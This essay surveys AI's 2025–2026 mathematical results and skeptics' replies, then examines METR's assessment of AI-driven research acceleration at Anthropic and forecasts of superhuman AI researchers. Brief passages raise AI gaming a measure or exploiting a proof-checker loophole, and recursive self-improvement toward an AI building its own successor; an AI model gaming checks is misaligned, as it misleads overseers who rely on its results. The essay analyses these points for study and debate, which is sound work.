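The range of a capability is the hardest thing to establish, because people can demonstrate only what they know how to judge. First Proof tests the last and best-specified stage of mathematical research, after somebody has chosen the question and developed the concepts needed to state it. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Even within this last stage, Astra's results varied widely, from seven of ten unpublished lemmas to two of 68 open Erdős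 problems.

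## How did skeptics respond when AI solved famous mathematical problems?

In sixteen months AI went from a high-school contest to the most famous open problem in mathematics. The results differ in how people checked them and how much of the work people did, and many of the skeptics' replies depend on those details.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The models worked unaided, but the organisers already had solutions to the problems.

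In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company had not fine-tuned the model for mathematics and that the model worked without human input. Mathematicians understood the proof well enough to adapt its main technique within a week and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

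The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An OpenAI model checked the proof in Lean. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the computing cost at $15 million or more and thought that probably nobody had yet read and understood the proof's 166 pages. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered the approach it built on. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had also been working on the problem, and Buckmaster's account of their part differs substantially from OpenAI's. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid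 swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

In October, OpenAI released 372 results and later refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle, and computer scientists had used it to argue that many problems are hard. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that a Claude model had found the core of the company's own refutation with no human input.

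On November 20 Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, very tightly limits the error in that estimate. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations responsible for Lean and its main library endorsed it the next day, and other mathematicians ran it independently. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that these checks also covered whether the code states the real hypothesis and whether it exploits a loophole in the software.

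Alpöge describes the work as a joint effort. He began with an easier version of the problem, then guided the search towards a setting where he might combine two ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

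### Who changed their minds, and when

Daniel Litt, the mathematician who complained of "pages of garbage" in the first round of First Proof, had bet a colleague in March 2025 that AI would not be able to write a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030. He put the chance that it would at 25%. New Scientist (2026) reported that by March 2026 he had written, "I now expect to lose this bet."

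Litt conceded before AI had solved any of the famous problems. Weaker evidence persuaded him, mainly that models had become useful on problems that come up in ordinary mathematical research. Someone who changes their mind on such evidence has less to explain when AI solves a famous problem. The bet is still open, since no one has yet had to judge an AI's paper against the best human work.

By August, Litt had given up his old claim about what AI could do and was objecting instead to how people use it. In *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), a talk at OpenAI, he accepted for the sake of argument that AI will become far better than people at mathematics, and told a story in which mathematical progress stalls anyway. He stressed that this was not a prediction, but some of it was already happening. Three groups had produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and both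 questions and answers were declining on MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians help each other.

Terence Tao has raised his assessment of AI in steps. He started out skeptical, but in 2023 he predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author by 2026. In April 2026 he said that models were good at finding easy problems in long lists, with "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In June he compared human experts to climbers who patiently scout the terrain, and said that models jump instead. In September he signed a statement that AI can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. Tao reported each stage of this five-month progress roughly as it happened.

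Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medalist, had less to retract because in 2000 he had predicted a short golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics, followed within the century by machines good enough to transform the subject. He still found it unpleasant when GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem he had spent a long time on.

Others described the limits of AI accurately, but their descriptions were soon out of date. In August, a few weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, The Decoder called the remaining Millennium problems as far out of reach for AI as for people. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude that month to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the relevant points obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's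 *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than it had been a week earlier. The proof came a little over three months later. Aaronson was more careful. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recounts being asked at a dinner on November 19 whether an AI proof was still several years off. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, then woke up to news of the proof.

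### "Wake me up when"

Two months earlier, Aaronson had lost patience with people who would not revise their views. He described a "shell game" in which a skeptic says of each achievement that nobody ever denied AI could do it, then asks to be woken when AI does the next thing. He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and his most skeptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem, which it had now done. He concluded that if he had seen the recent news in 2006, it would have looked to him like the beginning of a singularity, meaning runaway progress in AI, and he thought honesty required him to stand by that judgment.

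Aaronson names nobody in this complaint, which makes it hard to assess. A group can seem to shift its standards even when no member has. Suppose ten skeptics each name a different milestone, and AI passes one a year. One skeptic would concede each year, and an observer would hear "not yet" from the rest for nine years, although none of them had changed their standard.

Individual skeptics do shift their standards. This old habit is called the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, though it could do nothing except play chess.

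The reasonable conclusion was that Hofstadter had been wrong about chess. Before 1997, someone could believe both that top-level chess requires general intelligence and that no machine has it. After Deep Blue won, they had to give up one of those beliefs, and it made sense to give up the first because Deep Blue plainly couldn't do anything else. So the AI effect is sometimes just learning. It becomes a fault when a person decides after every achievement that the task didn't require general intelligence, whatever the machine can do, because then no achievement could count as evidence of it.

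The same argument is harder to make in 2026, because Deep Blue was a chess machine, whereas OpenAI describes the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture as a general one. Models of this kind also write software and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But they still cannot do many ordinary jobs that most people in 2006 probably assumed a machine able to solve a Millennium problem could do. Aaronson is right to keep to his old threshold, but part of the reasoning behind it may have been mistaken, as it was for chess.

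### A test for moved goalposts

Three questions help to separate a fair reinterpretation from a convenient one:

1. Did the person state a threshold before the result?
2. Did they say what meeting it would show?
3. Did they, or anyone else, make the new objection before the result?

A person who answers yes to the first two questions has to concede something when AI meets the threshold. The last question matters most for people who never set a threshold. An objection that first appears after the result may still be correct, but it deserves a closer look than one already in circulation, which cannot have been invented to explain the result away. People can nearly always find some difference between what happened and what would have impressed them.

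In 2025, the first mathematicians to doubt the importance of AI's Olympiad results reasonably pointed out that contest problems have known answers, so success on them might not carry over to open questions. Their objection set a clear test, which AI passed within a year by solving open questions, and the objection has since largely disappeared.

An August 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, set a higher standard. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's mathematical successes into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was impressive, but it borrowed ideas from algebraic number theory, and an expert in that field who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. No AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve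 a problem. The essay's two writers expected this to change, probably "sooner rather than later".

It is hard to say whether the autumn's results met that standard, because the essay doesn't explain how to recognise a new theory. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, said it used a completely new and bizarre code, "some alien craziness". That sounds like more than recombination. The Riemann proof looks more like recombination on an enormous scale, since it draws on most of modern number theory, and Alpöge calls one of its early steps a "descendant" of an argument that a Soviet mathematician had used on a related problem. But great human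 proofs also borrow heavily. The essay's other main claim, that AI was nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, has held up poorly for solving problems.

Gary Marcus's record is mixed. He had scoffed at Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts him among the commentators whom November's news surprised. He accepted the proof, which was a real concession, but doubted that a method built on proof-checking tools would carry over to other fields. That doubt fits his long-standing case for combining neural networks with explicit rules, so he is very unlikely to have invented it in response to the proof.

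He also stresses the months of expert guidance behind the proof. People had worried about human help in AI mathematics long before November, and some evidence supports Marcus. Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August, when a staff member simply set it the challenge, and succeeded after Alpöge had guided it. The model may also have improved in between, so nobody can say how much Alpöge's guidance helped. But human guidance is a weak general explanation for AI's success in mathematics. By the companies' own accounts, nobody steered the models that disproved Erdős's conjecture and found Claude's method for 3-SAT.

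| Reply | Threshold stated before? | Said what meeting it would show? | Objection older than the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litt's bet | Yes, with a date and odds | Yes, that AI can match the best mathematicians' papers | He raised none against the result |
| "Olympiad problems have known answers" | Yes, open questions | Partly | Yes |
| The essay on Schneier's site | Yes, but vague | Yes, a kind of creativity AI lacked | Yes |
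| Marcus on proof-checking tools | No | No | Yes |
| Marcus on human guidance | No | No | Yes, in general form |

The same questions apply to optimists. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in November that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other single problem, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If he is right, the proof passes the first question. His reason for taking it seriously also answers a fair objection to the earlier successes, that AI may have been solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it.

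### Is solving problems the point?

On September 11, days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). It did not dispute what AI could do. Within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures. Gowers, who broadly supported an earlier declaration on AI in mathematics, published his reasons for not signing this one.

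Tao had explained the reasoning in August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Mathematicians want to solve problems, develop theories, train students and understand the world. These goals used to go together, since a person who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique that others could learn. The number of solved problems was therefore a convenient measure of progress on the other goals. Tao applied Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. AI can produce a proof without the understanding that used to come with it, and companies have a financial reason to pursue achievements that make headlines.

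Tao's full list of what mathematicians want from a solution has five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it, explains it clearly, gets other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and works it into the textbooks in its best form. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, and Tao expects a backlog at the other three.

The medallists' point is older than the AI results. Tao quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians do not have a quota of theorems to fill and should judge their success by whether they help people think more clearly. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* had revived the argument before the results of the autumn. But the point is mainly about what mathematics is for, and bears on capability in a more limited way. When a person solves a great problem, colleagues infer that the person understands the subject deeply. If AI can solve one by a different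 route, that inference is weaker, and so is the inference that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could do everything else a great mathematician does.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he pointed out that mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before, when they accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for any one person to absorb. Needing many people to interpret an AI's output would therefore not be new.

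After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede took a harder line in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026). They argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share, because its special value is that anyone competent can in principle check it without trusting someone else. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem on similar grounds in 1979, so the demand was not a new standard, even though it came about a week after a proof that nobody understood. Their argument gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

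So far, mathematicians have begun to understand these proofs only some time after they appeared. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that within two weeks human experts had unpacked one of OpenAI's October proofs, which concerned a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. When Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Five days later, researchers at Anthropic released a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written an outline of the argument, but mathematicians still do not fully understand it.

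### Is mathematics just easy to check?

The skeptics' strongest remaining reply is that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. During training, a developer can reward a model for proofs that are correct rather than ones that only look convincing. After training, the model can make many attempts and keep only those that pass. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is over 99%, and a checker will find it. Without a checker, someone would have to look for about five correct answers among 5,000 plausible ones, and in medicine, checking just one may take a clinical trial.

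This objection predates the mathematical results. METR had already found that AI does much worse when people judge its work as a whole than when a program scores it, and Cotra had noticed that tasks she could specify easily were also easier for AI. Yudkowsky agrees that testability matters but draws the opposite conclusion from the skeptics. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test".

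Mathematics itself provides some of the best evidence for the reply, because it includes both kinds of task. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can check whether it is well explained. The models that excel at proving are poor at explaining. Tao finds that they dwell on trivial steps and hurry past, or even obscure, the new ideas. Moshkovitz called the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. The subject and the models are the same in both cases, so the gap cannot come from AI being stronger in mathematics than in other subjects.

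Easy checking leaves much of AI's success in mathematics unexplained. Mathematicians have had proof checkers for about fifty years, but these don't help find a proof. The Riemann hypothesis was as easy to check in August, when Claude failed, as in November. Some successes didn't depend on software, since people graded the Olympiad answers and could follow the disproof of Erdős's conjecture themselves. Ease of checking may explain why AI reached the top in mathematics before other fields, but its rapid final progress must also have had other causes, such as better models and Alpöge's guidance.

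The reply does badly on the other two questions. Marcus and others who rely on it seldom name a hard-to-check task and say how much an AI's success at it would change their minds. Until they do, they risk repeating what happened with earlier objections, because developers can make some of these tasks easy to check by inventing a test. For example, nobody can measure a proof's clarity exactly, but any program can count its lines, and Anthropic's researchers cut more than 17 million lines in five days.

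## Does faster AI research mean superintelligence is near?

Faster AI research means superintelligence is near only if the speed-up leads to further speed-ups and the resulting systems are good at more than AI research. In November 2026, METR published evidence of a large speed-up at Anthropic. Some forecasters concluded that superhuman AI was a year or two away, while others accepted much of the evidence but did not draw that conclusion.

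Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps researchers find better ways to build AI, and the better model that results gives them more help with the next one. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, traces the expectation that AI will outdo all earlier technological revolutions to this loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the end point, an AI that designs and develops its own successor without people. The company says that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

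AI can keep speeding up AI research without progress accelerating, because new ideas may also get harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement makes later research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9.6 months (12 × 1.2 / 1.5), the third takes 7.7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs 1.8 times as much work as the last, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3. AI helps equally in both scenarios, but progress slows in the latter because the work needed grows faster than the speed of research.

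The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up can also limit progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Experiments also need computing power, which a company has to buy. A system could also become excellent at AI research while staying mediocre at medicine or management.

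### What METR found at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

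The main public evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

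The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for why this last figure differs from the original estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and support the skeptics, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

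The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace. Including recent internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

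Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can apparently raise the pace of progress without setting off a runaway loop, so a second doubling of that pace does not by itself show that one has started. But METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent speed-up comes on top of most of the earlier one.

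### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was withholding information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they rested on redacted evidence.

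An outsider therefore has to judge METR's reliability as well as Anthropic's data. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of concluding that AI caused most of the acceleration if that were true, and a 20% chance if it were false. That conclusion would have a likelihood ratio of 4, so a reader who thought the claim was 20% likely should move to 50%. Even if someone inside the company found evidence with a ratio of 50, the ratio for a reader who saw only METR's conclusion would still be 4.

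Several details affect how much to trust that verdict. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. None of this shows that METR was wrong. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

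An earlier disclosure shows how much a public report can leave out. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

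The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little scientifically, but it matters under Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own filing for investors said that it "may imminently" do so. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

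### Two forecasts that moved

The AI Futures Project started from METR's figures. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, measured multiplicatively, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Lifland and colleagues use this figure to place Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

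They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their older model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

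The last method gives later dates if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because AI improves even faster in many of the runs that match only the November figure.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend on data from Anthropic and most depend directly on METR's estimate. One error could therefore move all the dates together. If the same calculation uses METR's figure for all developers, which is 1.4 instead of 2, it gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3.

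Someone who was confident in the older model should also have doubted the measurement. If METR had an 80% chance of reporting a speed-up this large when it was real, and a 10% chance when it was not, the report would raise a 4% prior that the speed-up was real to only 25%. The forecasters were evidently less confident in their model than that, and they now suspect that some part of it was wrong, though they could not determine which. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the report and thinks that people who updated a lot had been mistaken before it. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, yet Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

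Mathematics did more to change Patel's mind. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated research to fit so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

Patel grants that AI has been better at settling well-defined mathematical questions than at posing deep ones. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. But Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while an AI company will use a training recipe that works even if nobody understands it.

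Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew about attention, its main component, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years sooner. If many advances come from combining known ideas and testing the results, a tireless system that has read everything should be good at making such advances.

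One weakness in the comparison is that AI research, even if it can be checked, may take more time and computing power to check. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing an idea for training a model requires an experiment, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Patel also cites rapid growth in AI use. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work by mid-August. Before June, they had worked less than the people did. These figures measure how much work the companies delegate, not its value. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people had to intervene in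 over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

### How much faster do the researchers work?

For overall progress to double, AI has to speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works this out in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software improvements, such as better training methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software alone must supply the whole acceleration. Suppose it normally supplies between half and two-thirds of progress. Doubling the total then requires software progress to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
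2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on trend, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's rough figure for today is 10.

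An uplift of 10 in this sense is more useful than having ten times as many employees, because the extra employees would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Greenblatt, who calls this serial labour acceleration, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing even a fourfold acceleration (Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*).

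Anthropic's staff report an uplift close to Cotra's figure. In informal Slack polls, they clicked emojis to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the reported uplift had reached 12. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

METR has good reason to be careful about such reports. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. People can evidently misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much.

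That trial used tools from early 2025, so it cannot show that Anthropic's researchers are slow today. In newer data from METR (2026), programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result excluded a small slowdown. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers would not submit tasks they did not want to do without AI, which left out work where it helped most. Their growing reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it had become more useful, but it also makes the size of the benefit harder to measure.

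Surveys outside Anthropic give more modest figures. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much. METR still had some doubts about the size of these gains. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

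Output figures have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the calculation starts from an inflated figure. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

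### What would researchers give up?

Tadepalli tests the self-reports by asking what they would imply about choices. Greenblatt's model makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

A sevenfold serial speed-up multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. A company would have to give up 91% of its experimental compute to slow progress by the same factor. If the effective labour of researchers working in parallel grows only with the square root of their number, firing 98% of them would have the same effect, because one forty-ninth of the people would supply one-seventh of the effective labour. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either loss rather than give up their best models, and the claimed uplift of 12 implies even more extreme trades.

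OpenAI put a question of this kind to its own researchers. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the same model, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3:

- For compute, (1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 1.34.
- For headcount, √(1 / 0.6) ≈ 1.29.

An uplift that small would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The question is better than an emoji poll because it makes people weigh AI against something else they value. It also avoids a problem that Tadepalli suspects in the Anthropic polls, where people who would readily click "12x" might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive. With AI, Tadepalli took eight hours to write a review of METR's assessment that would otherwise have taken a working week, but does not think this fivefold gain applies to all work.

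Still, the two surveys measure different things. OpenAI's researchers compared current AI with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 itself provided an uplift of 1.5, the total would be about 2, still a sixth of the figure from Anthropic's polls. The surveys also come from different companies, and people may find it hard to imagine losing 40% of their colleagues. The true figure for Anthropic could be well above 2, but the polls are poor evidence that it is near 12.

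### More experiments, and Google's counterexample

If uplift is smaller than staff believe, something else must explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli suggests growth in computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that this experimental compute probably grew faster than usual, since a company has good reason to let researchers run more experiments when they become more productive.

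In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, even with no uplift from AI. Combining that with the 1.10 to 1.12 implied by OpenAI's survey gives roughly 1.4, the same as METR's estimate when it includes all developers' models. So a skeptic can explain the lower estimate without a large uplift from AI. The estimate of 1.9 is much harder to explain this way, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than OpenAI's survey implies.

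A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if Anthropic scaled up experimental compute in proportion to the uplift. Forecasts depend on this split, even if AI deserves credit for the past acceleration because Anthropic would not have bought the extra compute without AI making its researchers more productive. A company can run more copies of a model as soon as it has the chips, but to double its experiments it must take chips from other uses or wait for new ones. A feedback loop that needs ever more compute will therefore run more slowly than one that needs only better AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot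 see how METR accounted for compute.

Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 also includes results on research automation. Tadepalli finds them closer to OpenAI's results than to METR's description of Anthropic.

Tadepalli had dismissed Google as a contender, almost entirely because Tadepalli believed OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger internal models and would therefore stay ahead. Then new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. If AI's help with research already decided which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli admits that Google may still trail in unreleased models. Google also has a lot of compute, so its recovery fits the view that compute still matters more than AI's help with research.

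### Does skill at AI research carry over?

Even if METR is right about both the pace and the cause, Tadepalli's first objection still stands, because surpassing experts in other fields may take data that AI research cannot supply. In the AI Futures Project's model, surpassing those experts is another milestone that faster AI research will bring sooner. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how the figures relate to broader ability.

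A reader named Jim raised a version of this objection to Patel. Jim used AI every day at work and had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that current AI could not replace most workers, but his forecast only requires AI to be good at research. That research would then produce systems that are better at everything else.

Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part of improving a system by trial and error. Wu said researchers must first turn a vague goal into a measure that the system cannot game, and then collect data that teaches what the measure is supposed to capture. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which pretraining tries to improve. Patel's other examples included how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system trained only on writing from before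 1700 could work out general relativity.

His study with Jerry Han had found that improvements in data filtering and synthetic text were important, and he argued that people who knew only machine learning could make them. If this holds generally, a superhuman AI researcher could improve its own training data without help from doctors or lawyers. But the study concerned pretraining, which starts from text that people have already written. It is weaker evidence about skills that nobody has written down, or about jobs where a decision's outcome takes months to appear.

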